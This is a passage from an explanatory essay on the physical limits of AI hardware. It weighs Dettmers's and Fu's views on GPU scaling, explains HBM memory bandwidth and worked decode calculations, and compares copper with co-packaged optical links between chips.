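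The estimate also has little bearing on Dettmers's main concern, because it counts only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM takes about 80 picojoules, while one 16-bit operation takes about 0.15. A chip therefore has to use each number it fetches about 500 times before the arithmetic uses as much energy as the fetch. Designers can arrange a lot of reuse in some workloads, and Dally showed measurements from an experimental Nvidia accelerator that spent most of its energy on arithmetic. The limit doesn't apply to analogue, optical or reversible computing, which work on different principles.

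### Fu's reply

Dan Fu published a reply, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, within days of Dettmers's post. Fu teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs, at the cloud company Together AI. The company's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Fu argues that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often reach only about 20% utilization, and that utilization when serving models is often in single digits. Training with 4-bit numbers would add to the gains from raising utilization. He also calls existing models a "lagging indicator", because developers trained them on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had not yet produced any models.

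Together AI concluded that better co-design of software and hardware could improve performance by another order of magnitude. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it rents out GPUs and sells software that makes them run models faster. Dettmers also has a stake, though a less direct one, because he develops small open models, which would look better if scaling up stopped improving results.

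There is good evidence that software can get much more out of a chip. Dally said that when the H100 was new, Nvidia's engineers made it 2.5 to 3 times faster on standard benchmarks in six months without changing the hardware. But developers can use Fu's reserve only once. Raising utilization from 20% to 40% doubles the useful work, and moving training from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers could double it again. This fourfold gain would support growth of 5x a year for about ten months, or 2.5x a year for a year and a half. Getting the full order of magnitude from these two sources would take 100% utilization, which no large training run comes near.

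The low figures for serving also partly reflect the problem Dettmers described, because memory limits the speed of decode. Better kernels can reduce the waste but can't make the memory faster. When Dettmers and Fu debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers stressed data movement, while Fu stressed the performance that poor software leaves unused. Both problems can contribute to idle time on the same chip.

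### What 2026 showed

Utilization was as low as Fu claimed, and hard to raise. The Information reported in *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* (2026) that xAI, with about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, had a utilization rate of around 11% in the spring. A researcher at a rival company called this appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%. A company at 11% could more than triple its useful computing by reaching 40%, without buying more chips, but a company already near 40% has much less to gain.

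Four-bit numbers came into practical use with models such as V4, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, V4 uses 4-bit weights in its expert layers, each of which handles only some of the tokens, and 8-bit weights in its attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. Developers were thus still benefiting from a feature that Dettmers had listed as the last of its kind. The attention layers stayed at 8 bits, which suggests that going below 4 throughout a model will be difficult.

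Fu's point about lagging models has held up only in part. Companies built much larger clusters in 2026, but even the largest known training run would have needed only a small part of the biggest cluster. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* points out that the first batches of new chips are too small to serve a flagship model to every user, so it makes sense to use them for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, on the next model. The clusters do have unused capacity, but developers won't necessarily use it for one giant training run.

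Dettmers's forecast of one or two more years of scaling runs until the end of 2027, but the first year went against the shorter version. Training compute set a new record in September, and companies kept adding capacity at about 2.5x a year. As he had predicted, much of that growth came from buying more chips at rapidly rising expense. This suggests that the constraint is money, whereas he had called further scaling physically infeasible.

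Nvidia's Rubin is a harder test of Dettmers's claim about GPUs. Nvidia advertises it at 3.5 times the B200's speed for training with 4-bit numbers. Both chips have two full-size dies, so neither a new number format nor more silicon area explains the gain. However, Rubin draws more power, so the improvement per joule is smaller, and 3.5x is Nvidia's own figure for peak arithmetic speed. Dettmers originally complained that such peaks mean little unless memory can supply the data.

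## The view that memory is the main limit

Other engineers share Dettmers's concern about memory but think arithmetic can still improve a good deal. In their view, AI hardware is mainly short of fast, large and affordable memory. Two Google engineers, Ma and Patterson (2026), argued in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the slow part of serving language models is limited by memory and latency rather than by arithmetic.

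This worry predates AI accelerators. William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995, and *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) summarizes their reasoning. Suppose a processor finds 80% of its data in a cache and fetches the other 20% from DRAM. If each fetch takes more than five clock cycles, fetching averages more than one cycle per operation, and faster arithmetic does not speed up the program.

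Gholami and colleagues found that over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew about 60,000-fold, while DRAM bandwidth grew about 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips about 30-fold. These are annual gains of roughly 73%, 26% and 18%.

They also ran two language models on an Intel processor. BERT-Base reads a whole text at once, while GPT-2 writes one token at a time. The models are almost the same size and do almost the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because the processor had to fetch the model's weights again for every token. The processor handled only one request at a time, which is the worst case for memory.

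### How high-bandwidth memory is built

HBM gets its speed from having many data wires. Ma and Patterson compare a stack of HBM4 with an ordinary DDR5 memory module, both of which send 6.4 billion bits per second over each wire. The module has 64 data wires and delivers 51 gigabytes per second, while the HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires and delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second.

A circuit board has no room for so many wires, so the memory has to sit in the same package as the processor. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, a report for SemiAnalysis, describe how manufacturers build it:

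1. The memory maker etches tiny holes through each DRAM die and fills them with metal. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry power and signals to the dies above, so the top die needs none.
2. The memory maker grinds the dies thin and bonds 8 or 12 of them on top of a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the stack and the processor.
3. A packaging company such as TSMC mounts the stacks and the processor side by side on an interposer, a layer of silicon or organic material with much finer wiring than a circuit board.

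Stacking has drawbacks. The vias take up so much room that SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for the equivalent DDR4. Each extra layer also adds a bond that can fail and ruin the stack. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of stacks with eight DRAM dies work, compared with 89% of those with twelve and 85% of those with sixteen. Patel and colleagues note that real losses grow faster than this, because slight unevenness that is harmless in one layer adds up over many.

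HBM stacks also cannot simply get taller, because they have to be level with the processor beside them. The industry height limit was 720 micrometres and is now 775, the thickness of a standard silicon wafer. Fitting more layers into that height requires thinner dies, which warp and break more easily. Stacks are also hard to cool, and DRAM tolerates heat badly. In large data centres, HBM faults are the leading cause of GPU failures.

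### Why the processor's edge limits the number of stacks

Longer wires would add delay and use more energy, so each memory stack has to sit right against the processor. The stacks can use only two of the processor's four edges, because the other two carry the links to other chips. Engineers call this available edge the shoreline. Making a processor larger is only a partial solution, because doubling the length of each side quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge.

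Joining dies together has a similar drawback. Nvidia's B200 has twice as much processor silicon as the H100, but the number of stacks rose only from five to eight. Faster stacks made up the difference. Ma and Patterson list the best that each generation of HBM can offer:

| Generation | Year | Data wires | Gigabits per second per wire | Gigabytes per second per stack | Most dies | Most gigabytes per stack |
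|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 |

Bandwidth and capacity per stack each grew 16-fold in 13 years, or about 24% a year. Until HBM3E, all the extra bandwidth came from sending bits faster over each wire. HBM4 instead doubles the number of wires. Products often run below the maximums in the table. The H100's five stacks could deliver 4.1 terabytes per second at their maximum, but SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the chip at 3.35.

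### One step of decode, worked through

The roofline model, which compares a workload's arithmetic intensity with the chip's own balance of arithmetic and bandwidth, also gives the time that a step takes:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The rule takes the larger of the two instead of adding them because a chip can fetch the next layer's weights while it computes the current layer.

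In May 2026 Epoch AI applied this rule to Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. The model has a trillion weights of half a byte each, or 500 gigabytes in all. The rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes per second, so reading every weight once takes 0.87 milliseconds.

All the users in a batch share that read, but each adds a KV cache and some arithmetic. For a user with 8,500 tokens of earlier text, the cache is about 0.3 gigabytes, which the rack reads in 0.52 microseconds. Epoch AI's published calculation contains two values for the arithmetic, equivalent to 0.3 and 0.5 microseconds per token.

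The model's design supports the lower one. Each token passes through about 32 billion of the trillion weights, which takes 64 billion operations, or 0.09 microseconds at the rack's 4-bit speed. Relating the token to the previous 8,500 tokens takes about 72 billion more operations, or 0.20 microseconds at the 8-bit speed, for a total of 0.29 microseconds.

The choice matters for very large batches. At 0.5 microseconds, arithmetic would take almost as long as reading the caches, so a large enough batch would keep both the arithmetic units and the memory busy. But at 0.29 microseconds, the arithmetic units can be busy at most about 56% of the time during decode, however many users share the rack.

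| Users in the batch | Moving data | Arithmetic | Time arithmetic units are busy | Tokens per second from the rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 ms | 0.03 ms | 3% | 109,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.39 ms | 0.29 ms | 21% | 720,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.07 ms | 2.9 ms | 48% | 1,650,000 |

The table assumes that the rack reads all the weights at every step, but with small batches it reads only some of them. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights belong to blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For a single user, the rack therefore reads about 16 of the 500 gigabytes per token.

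DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same type, has 256 experts in each such layer and sends each token to eight. If it chose them at random, one token would use 3% of the experts, ten tokens would use 27% and a hundred would use 96%. The full 0.87 milliseconds therefore applies to batches of about a hundred or more. In smaller batches, each new user adds more weights to read, so batching saves less than it would in a model that uses all its weights for every token.

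### Larger batches, longer texts and guessed tokens

Operators can use the idle arithmetic units to process the inputs for the next batch of answers while the chips decode the current one, a technique called chunked prefill. In Epoch AI's example, each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The prefill takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user and the decode another 0.3. Moving the data takes 869 milliseconds for the whole batch plus 0.5 per user. The two totals are equal at about 1,100 users, or 870 with Epoch AI's higher figure for decode arithmetic. Beyond that point, arithmetic limits the service as a whole, even though decode alone would still be limited by memory.

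Longer texts increase both the data read from memory and the arithmetic. At 128,000 tokens, one user's cache takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, and reading the caches of 110 users takes as long as reading all the weights. At 8,500 tokens each, it would take about 1,700 users to reach that point. But prefill arithmetic grows faster than cache reading, because the model relates each input token to all the earlier ones. Epoch AI found that with inputs of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 130 users. It estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens per second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000.

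These figures assume that every input is new, which is seldom true of AI agents. An agent resends its growing conversation at each step. If the server has kept the cache from the previous step, it only has to process the new part, so it skips most of the prefill and is left with decode. But the caches take up memory, and SemiAnalysis reported that long conversations strain HBM capacity, so servers have to move some caches to ordinary DRAM or solid-state drives. The best balance between arithmetic and memory therefore depends on the job, and *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that it varies so much between agent workloads that data centres will need several kinds of hardware.

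Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the chips have to read the weights. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. According to Epoch AI, the best versions triple the output of decode at a given batch size. Total output rises only 1.6x to 2x, because the technique doesn't speed up prefill. Each pass also does more arithmetic each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic becomes the limit with fewer users. In the example above, the balance point falls from about 1,100 users to about 250, ignoring the work wasted on wrong guesses.

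Developers have also redesigned the models to use less memory. By Patel and Singh's figures, GPT-3 needed 19.3 gigabytes of cache for a text of 4,000 tokens, about 15 times as much as Llama 3 70B, although GPT-3 has only 2.5 times as many weights. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache, which saves a lot of memory but roughly quadruples the arithmetic in the attention layers. That developers accept the extra arithmetic is good evidence that they find memory scarcer.

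### What the benchmark runs show

Real racks fall well short of these ideal figures. Epoch AI adjusted three numbers in its calculation to match the times measured in 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, the model's predecessor, on Nvidia GPUs. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step.

Taken at face value, these efficiencies make memory scarcer than the specifications suggest. The rack is specified to do 625 8-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but with these efficiencies it can do about 1,350. However, Epoch AI did not model the links between GPUs separately, so the 30% partly reflects time the chips spend exchanging results rather than slow memory.

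The fixed delay matters even more for the speed each user sees. At 30% of peak bandwidth, reading all the weights takes 2.9 milliseconds. A step for 100 users then takes about 8 milliseconds, so each user gets about 125 tokens per second without speculative decoding. Even with infinitely fast memory, the 5-millisecond delay would limit each user to at most 200 tokens per second.

Total output, by contrast, is limited mainly by arithmetic in Epoch AI's estimate for one rack using chunked prefill and speculative decoding. Including the measured inefficiencies lowered the estimate from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000, or 63% of the original figure. That is close to the 65% efficiency of the arithmetic. If memory had been the limit, output would have fallen to around 30%. A company that processes new, fairly short inputs in bulk therefore has less to gain from faster memory than one that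 sells quick answers or runs agents on long tasks.

### Ma and Patterson's case

Ma and Patterson argue that most recent changes in language models make decode harder for existing hardware. Mixture-of-experts models have more weights to store. Reasoning models generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which lengthens the cache. Longer inputs, retrieved documents, images and video also add to the cache. Diffusion models are the exception, because they produce all their tokens at once and then refine them. This takes more arithmetic, which Ma and Patterson call "relatively easy to deliver". They add that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for serving language models, and that companies had mostly scaled down systems built for training.

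Their other concern is delay in the links. During decode, chips exchange many small messages. A 100-kilobyte message takes only about 0.1 microseconds to send at 900 gigabytes per second, but setting up the exchange typically takes a few microseconds. Reducing the delay therefore helps much more than adding bandwidth. The 5-millisecond delay in the benchmark runs is consistent with this, though it also includes time lost to software and to uneven loads between chips.

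Ma and Patterson cite the rising price of HBM as evidence that memory won't catch up by itself. From 2023 to 2025, HBM's price rose about 35%, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, which they attribute to the growing difficulty of making taller stacks from denser dies. The price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell between 2022 and 2025, by 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth.

But the price of HBM also depends on demand. Patel and colleagues found that SK Hynix and Micron earned higher margins on HBM than on their other memory, even after losing more of it to defects. Part of the price increase is therefore profit, which more factories and competition could reduce. Ordinary memory also became much more expensive in 2026. Ma and Patterson acknowledge this but expect the prices of HBM and ordinary memory to keep diverging in the long run.

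Ma and Patterson's evidence on DRAM density is harder to attribute to the market. Each DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor. The cells are difficult to shrink because the capacitor must hold enough charge for the chip to read it reliably. Dies of 8 gigabits came out in 2014, and Ma and Patterson expect a fourfold increase from that size to take more than ten years, compared with three to six years for earlier fourfold increases. This implies that annual growth has fallen from 26–59% to less than 15%, and building more factories won't restore it. Taller stacks of dies have partly compensated, but their height is limited too. Ma and Patterson propose research on stacked flash memory, processing near memory, stacking memory directly with logic, and links with less delay.

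Most of this concerns serving. Patel and colleagues note that arithmetic is more often the limit in ordinary training. They add that reinforcement learning, a growing part of training, consists largely of generating text, so the memory problem of decode also affects training.

### Why the world's memory bandwidth has grown faster than its arithmetic

Ma and Patterson also compare growth rates. Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, or about 55% a year, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, or about 33% a year. They expect the gap to keep widening. Yet Epoch AI found that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips was growing 4.1x a year, faster than their total arithmetic speed, which was growing 3.4x.

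The number of chips can't explain the difference, since buying twice as many of the same chip doubles both totals. Epoch AI's figures mean that the average chip in use gained about 20% a year in bandwidth relative to its arithmetic. The two findings are compatible because they cover different years and different kinds of arithmetic. Ma and Patterson's comparison ends in 2022 and counts operations on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations use and AI models hardly ever do. Since then, Nvidia has given memory more attention, as SemiAnalysis's specifications show:

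| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth compared with H100 | 8-bit arithmetic compared with H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 1x | 1x |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1.4x | 1x |
| B200 | 180 GB | 2.4x | 2.3x |

The H200 has the H100's processor but more and faster memory, so every one sold raised the average. The B200 kept roughly the same balance as the H100. Dally's figures are for a slightly faster version of the B200, with 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic speed, but the balance is still close. Using 4-bit numbers doubles the B200's arithmetic speed again. The balance stays the same if the weights and the cache are also stored in 4 bits, because each number then takes half as long to fetch.

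Bandwidth could again fall behind arithmetic with Rubin. Its advertised arithmetic speed is 3.5 times the B200's, so it would need 28 terabytes per second of bandwidth to keep pace. Its eight stacks of HBM4 would deliver about 16 terabytes per second at the speed in Ma and Patterson's table. Suppliers can run the stacks faster than that, but closing the gap would require an increase of about 70%.

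The world's capacity to serve AI agents recently grew 4.6x in one year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6x, so each unit of arithmetic came with about 1.8 times as much serving capacity as a year earlier. The 4.6x figure comes from *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which combined chip sales with the index that Epoch AI's Li introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). In May, Epoch AI had expected capacity to serve a fixed model to grow only as fast as arithmetic. The new result supports the claim that memory and links largely determine how well chips serve agents, but it counts against the more pessimistic belief that memory must fall ever further behind.

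A comparison of two Nvidia racks suggests how much memory capacity can contribute. The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 and the same bandwidth. When SemiAnalysis ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on both across a range of settings, the GB300 rack produced up to 2.83 times as many tokens, which SemiAnalysis attributed to the extra memory. The GB300 also does 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster, but that alone would account for a gain of only 1.5x.

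Most of the growth in the world's memory bandwidth has nonetheless come from buying more HBM. If bandwidth per stack grows at its long-run rate of 24% a year, total bandwidth can grow 4.1x a year only if the number of stacks in use grows about 3.3x a year. Faster stacks would account for roughly 15% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and the rest would have to come from memory makers producing more stacks.

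## The view that light should replace copper between chips

Links between chips are slower than memory, and many engineers think they can't get much faster with copper wires. Data centres already send data as light through glass fibres for scale-out links between racks. These engineers propose doing the same for scale-up links, which still run almost entirely on copper. In their SemiAnalysis study *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) expect optics near the chip to drive most of the growth in scale-up bandwidth later this decade.

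### Why copper struggles at high speeds

An electrical signal fades as it travels along a wire, and high frequencies fade fastest. One reason is the skin effect, which confines a rapidly changing current to the surface of the metal. At 200 gigabits per second per lane (a single data path), the current flows in a layer only about 0.3 micrometres deep, so most of the copper carries almost no current. The insulation also absorbs more energy at higher frequencies. These losses multiply with distance. If one metre of cable lets through a tenth of the power, two metres let through a hundredth.

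Engineers keep the frequency down by using four voltage levels instead of two, so that each pulse carries two bits. The levels are then only a third as far apart, so noise can more easily turn one into another. Circuits called SerDes, at the edge of each chip, merge many slow streams into a fast one and correct the distortion, which takes energy and time. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) reports that a 200-gigabit signal loses 22 decibels between the processor and a socket at the edge of the circuit board, so less than 1% of its power arrives. Getting the signal that far takes about 3.5 picojoules per bit, and sending it on through a passive copper cable, which has no electronics inside, brings the total to 5 picojoules per bit.

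Kohli and Teissier estimate that a passive cable can reach just under one metre at this speed, while Patel and colleagues estimate two metres at most. In *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*, Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues (2025) expect the reach to fall to tens of centimetres at 448 gigabits per second. Chips in the cable can extend the reach to three metres by regenerating the signal, but they use another 1.1 picojoules per bit. They also don't save space, and Nvidia's 72-chip rack already contains more than 5,000 copper cables totalling 3.2 kilometres.

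Nearly all past growth in link bandwidth has come from faster lanes. Between the first and fifth generations of NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up link, the speed of each lane rose tenfold, while the number of lanes per GPU rose only from 32 to 36.

### How a bit travels as light

In most designs, the laser shines steadily and a modulator near the chip encodes the data by letting more or less of the light through. Nvidia uses ring modulators, loops of silicon 5 to 15 micrometres across. Light of one wavelength resonates in the loop, which draws it out of the main path. A small voltage shifts the resonance to another wavelength, so the light stays on the main path.

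The fibre absorbs almost none of the light over the length of a data hall. At the far end, a photodetector turns the light into a weak current, which an amplifier turns into a voltage that the receiving chip can read. The modulator, its driver circuit, the detector and the amplifier make up an optical engine.

A temperature change of 2°C shifts a ring's resonance far enough to spoil the signal, so each ring has a heater that keeps its temperature constant. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *CPO Is Extending The Limits Of What's Possible In AI Data Centers* estimated that each ring takes 1 to 10 milliwatts. Ten milliwatts adds only 0.05 picojoules per bit at 200 gigabits per second, but 1 picojoule per bit at 10 gigabits per second. Lasers are also sensitive to heat and are often the first part to fail, so most designs put them in a separate plug-in module. The laser must then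 be stronger, because some light escapes at each connection on the way to the chip.

One fibre can carry many wavelengths at once, because they pass through the glass without disturbing each other. Each ring acts on only one wavelength, so a row of rings can write a separate stream of data onto each wavelength, and a second row at the far end can separate the streams. Sixteen wavelengths at 112 gigabits per second give 1.8 terabits per second on one fibre.

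This matters because fibres are thick compared with the wires on a chip. At most eight fit along a millimetre of edge. If half of them send and half receive, and each carries one wavelength at 200 gigabits per second, that millimetre provides 0.8 terabits per second in each direction. Adding wavelengths to each fibre multiplies that figure without taking up more of the edge.

### Where to turn electricity into light

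The main optical designs differ in how far the electrical signal travels before it becomes light:

- **Pluggable modules** sit in sockets on the front panel, 15 to 30 centimetres from the chip. Most contain a signal processor, which can use half the module's power. "Linear" modules leave it out and rely on the chip's own SerDes to correct the signal.
- **Near-packaged optics** put the optical engine on a separate base beside the chip's package, usually in a socket.
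- **Co-packaged optics (CPO)** put the optical engine inside the package, up to a few centimetres from the chip.
- **An optical layer beneath the chip** cuts the electrical path to less than a tenth of a millimetre. Lightmatter, the company where Bernadskiy and colleagues work, sells a design of this kind called Passage.

The energy figures below, from Kohli and Teissier and from Bernadskiy and colleagues, include the energy used by the laser and the electrical interface on the chips.

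| Design | Picojoules per bit | Terabits per second per millimetre of chip edge | Reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive copper | 5 | 0.4 to 1 | 1 to 2 m | Replace the cable |
| Pluggable module | 13.5 to 21 | 0.4 to 1 | Hundreds of metres | Swap the module by hand |
| Linear pluggable module | 10 to 13 | 0.4 to 1 | Hundreds of metres | Swap the module by hand |
| Near-packaged optics | Between pluggable and CPO | 0.4 to 1 | Hundreds of metres | Open the machine and change the engine |
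| CPO | 8 to 12 | 0.4 to 1 now, about 4 planned | Hundreds of metres | Laser plugs in, but a failed engine may cost the whole package |
| Optical layer beneath the chip | 4.3 | About 0.8 in one design | Up to about 1 km | Laser plugs in; other faults mean rerouting data or replacing the processor |

Sources measure bandwidth per millimetre differently, so only large differences in that column are meaningful. Patel and colleagues note that Nvidia's first CPO switches send no more data per millimetre than chips with pluggable modules, because the switches still use ordinary SerDes. The planned figure of 4 depends on moving the optical engines onto the interposer, next to the processor and HBM. Liang (2026) reported in *Nvidia unveils OOI CPO prototype for post-2028 AI needs* that Nvidia had shown a prototype of this arrangement. An optical layer beneath the chip can receive signals from anywhere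 on the chip, but the fibres still leave at the edge.

Vendors' energy figures often leave out the electrical interface. Patel and colleagues report that a pluggable module uses 16 to 17 watts to carry 800 gigabits per second, while Nvidia's switch with co-packaged optics uses 4 to 5 watts for the same bandwidth, including its lasers. This reduces energy use by 73%, from about 21 to 6 picojoules per bit, but neither figure includes the SerDes, the electrical interface on the switch chip.

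The main disagreement about CPO is how much energy the SerDes adds. Both totals in the table start from about 7 picojoules for the engine and laser. Kohli and Teissier add little more than 1 picojoule for the SerDes, because the signal travels only a short distance. Bernadskiy and colleagues add 5, as much as for a signal that has to cross the board, which makes Lightmatter's own product look better by comparison. With either figure added to the numbers from Patel and colleagues, CPO still uses roughly 60% to 73% less energy than pluggable modules. Lightmatter's figure of 4.3 picojoules is less certain, because nearly half of it is an estimate for the interface that is based on another design.

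### Larger scale-up groups

The best argument for optics is that it would let hundreds or thousands of chips work as one scale-up group. With copper, every chip in the group has to sit within a metre or two of the switches. Nvidia therefore packs 72 GPUs into one rack that draws about 120 kilowatts, and its planned Kyber rack holds 144 GPU packages. Such racks are hard to build, power and cool. With optics, a company could spread the group over several ordinary racks. Huawei already links 384 accelerators this way with pluggable modules, which use a lot of power.

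Mixture-of-experts models gain the most from optical links. The experts that a token needs may be on any chip in the group, so all the chips must exchange data at every layer. Bernadskiy and colleagues cite measurements in which this exchange took 47% of the time for a forward pass, even over scale-up links. If the experts don't all fit in one scale-up group, some of the traffic has to use the much slower scale-out links.

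They modelled the training of such a model, with 4.7 trillion weights, on 32,768 GPUs. The copper system had groups of 144 GPU packages with 14.4 terabits per second per package, and the optical system had groups of 512 with 32 terabits per second per package. Training was 1.6 times faster with optics when each token used one of 32 large experts, and 2.7 times faster when it used eight of 256 small ones. When both systems had groups of 512, optics was only 1.3 to 1.4 times faster, so larger groups contributed more to the 2.7-fold gain than faster links did.

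The example also suits optics unusually well, because in every version of the model a full set of experts occupies exactly 512 GPUs, which just fits the optical group and is far too large for the copper one. A model whose experts fit on 144 GPUs would gain much less from optics.

Prefill also benefits, because the chips exchange large blocks of results. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026), another Lightmatter study, modelled a group of 1,152 GPUs with four times the bandwidth of Nvidia's current links. For inputs of 8,000 tokens on 72 GPUs, throughput rose from 4,000 to 9,000 tokens per second per GPU. The copper rack also holds 72 GPUs, so this gain came entirely from the extra bandwidth. For inputs of 128,000 tokens, which benefit from more than one rack, prefill was up to 2.9 times faster.

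### Why more bandwidth doesn't remove delay

Light in a fibre travels no faster than a signal in a good copper cable. Both take about 5 nanoseconds per metre. Bernadskiy and colleagues use a standard formula for the time an exchange takes:

time = fixed delay + (size of message ÷ bandwidth)

Optics mainly shortens the part of the transfer time that depends on bandwidth. Suppose the fixed delay is 3 microseconds, including software, and optics raises the bandwidth from 900 to 3,600 gigabytes per second. An exchange of 100 megabytes then takes 31 microseconds instead of 114. Decode gains much less from the extra bandwidth than training or prefill does, because its messages are small and the fixed delay takes up nearly all their time.

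Optics can reduce the fixed delay indirectly. CPO, for example, removes the signal processor in the module. Coherent's *Wide-and-Slow VCSEL Co-Packaged Optics* (2026) claims that electrical signals take hundreds of nanoseconds to reach the edge of the board. That looks high, since Bernadskiy and colleagues put the whole delay of a scale-up network at only 100 to 250 nanoseconds. They put the delay of a scale-out network at 2 to 10 microseconds, so a larger scale-up group helps decode if it keeps small messages off the scale-out links.

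A larger group also adds some delay. Light takes 150 nanoseconds to cross thirty metres of fibre, about as long as an entire trip within a rack. Lightmatter advertises a reach of one kilometre, but crossing that distance takes 5 microseconds, as slow as a scale-out link. A scale-up group therefore has to stay within some tens of metres.

Another limit is that a single layer of switches can connect only as many GPUs as each switch has ports. Two layers of switches with *k* ports each can connect 2(*k*/2)² GPUs, or 131,072 when *k* is 512, but a message may then have to pass through three switches instead of one.

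### Moving memory away from the processor

The processor's edge has room for only a few stacks of HBM. Microsoft's *Breaking the networking wall in AI infrastructure* suggests that efficient optical links would let designers place memory outside the package and greatly increase its capacity and bandwidth.

This would require much more efficient links than those on sale. A B300's memory delivers 8 terabytes, or 64 terabits, per second. Sending one terabit per second at 1 picojoule per bit takes one watt, so carrying all that data by light would take about 500 watts at the lower estimate for CPO and 275 watts at Lightmatter's figure, while a whole B200 draws up to 1,200 watts. At 1 picojoule per bit the links would take only 64 watts, but figures that low for a complete link are still projections.

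Delay is less of an obstacle. Placing the memory ten metres away adds about 100 nanoseconds to each request, roughly the time DRAM itself takes to respond. The weights the processor will need are known in advance, so it can request them early.

### The case for copper

Over a metre or so, copper is cheaper and simpler, and it uses less energy than the optical products now on sale. Nvidia's 72-chip rack moves about 130 terabytes per second over its scale-up links. By the table's figures, carrying that traffic takes about 5 kilowatts with copper and 8 to 12 with CPO. In 2024 Nvidia said that pluggable modules would have needed 20 kilowatts.

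Some advocates of optics have claimed that the crossover comes at a much shorter distance. *High Density Vertical Optical Interconnects for Passive Assembly* (2022) states that light uses less energy than copper beyond one millimetre at speeds above 100 gigabits per second. That may be possible in principle, but products are far from achieving it.

A passive copper cable also has no laser to wear out and no fibre ends to collect dust. According to Microsoft, optical links fail up to 100 times as often as copper ones. CPO makes a failure more expensive because one faulty engine can mean replacing a whole package instead of a module, as Yi and Wilkerson (2026) argue in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*. They add that the energy used to keep the optics at a stable temperature can cancel part of the saving. Manufacturing losses also add up. One of Nvidia's switch packages has 36 optical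 engines, and if each attachment succeeded 99% of the time, only about 70% of the packages would have no faults.

Copper links can still improve too. Nvidia's Rubin sends data both ways over the same wires at once, which doubles the bandwidth per GPU to 14.4 terabits per second without making each lane faster. Designers can also run cables straight from the chip's package, which avoids the signal loss of the circuit board. Patel and colleagues think this "co-packaged copper" could make 448 gigabits per second per lane practical within a rack, and they expect it to coexist with co-packaged optics.

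Nvidia has used copper wherever it will reach. Its first CPO switches serve scale-out links. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) describes one such network, which joins more than 10,000 GPUs at the cloud company Lambda. Patel and colleagues expect the main move to optical scale-up links to come with Feynman, which Nvidia plans for 2028.

Energy per bit will matter much more as bandwidth grows. Chen (2026) reported in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* that Nvidia plans to raise bandwidth per rack from 130 terabytes per second to more than 1,000. At the current 8 to 12 picojoules per bit, co-packaged optics (CPO) links would use 64 to 96 kilowatts per rack. Copper would use 40 kilowatts if it stayed at 5 picojoules per bit, but it probably couldn't fit that much bandwidth into the space.

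### Options in between

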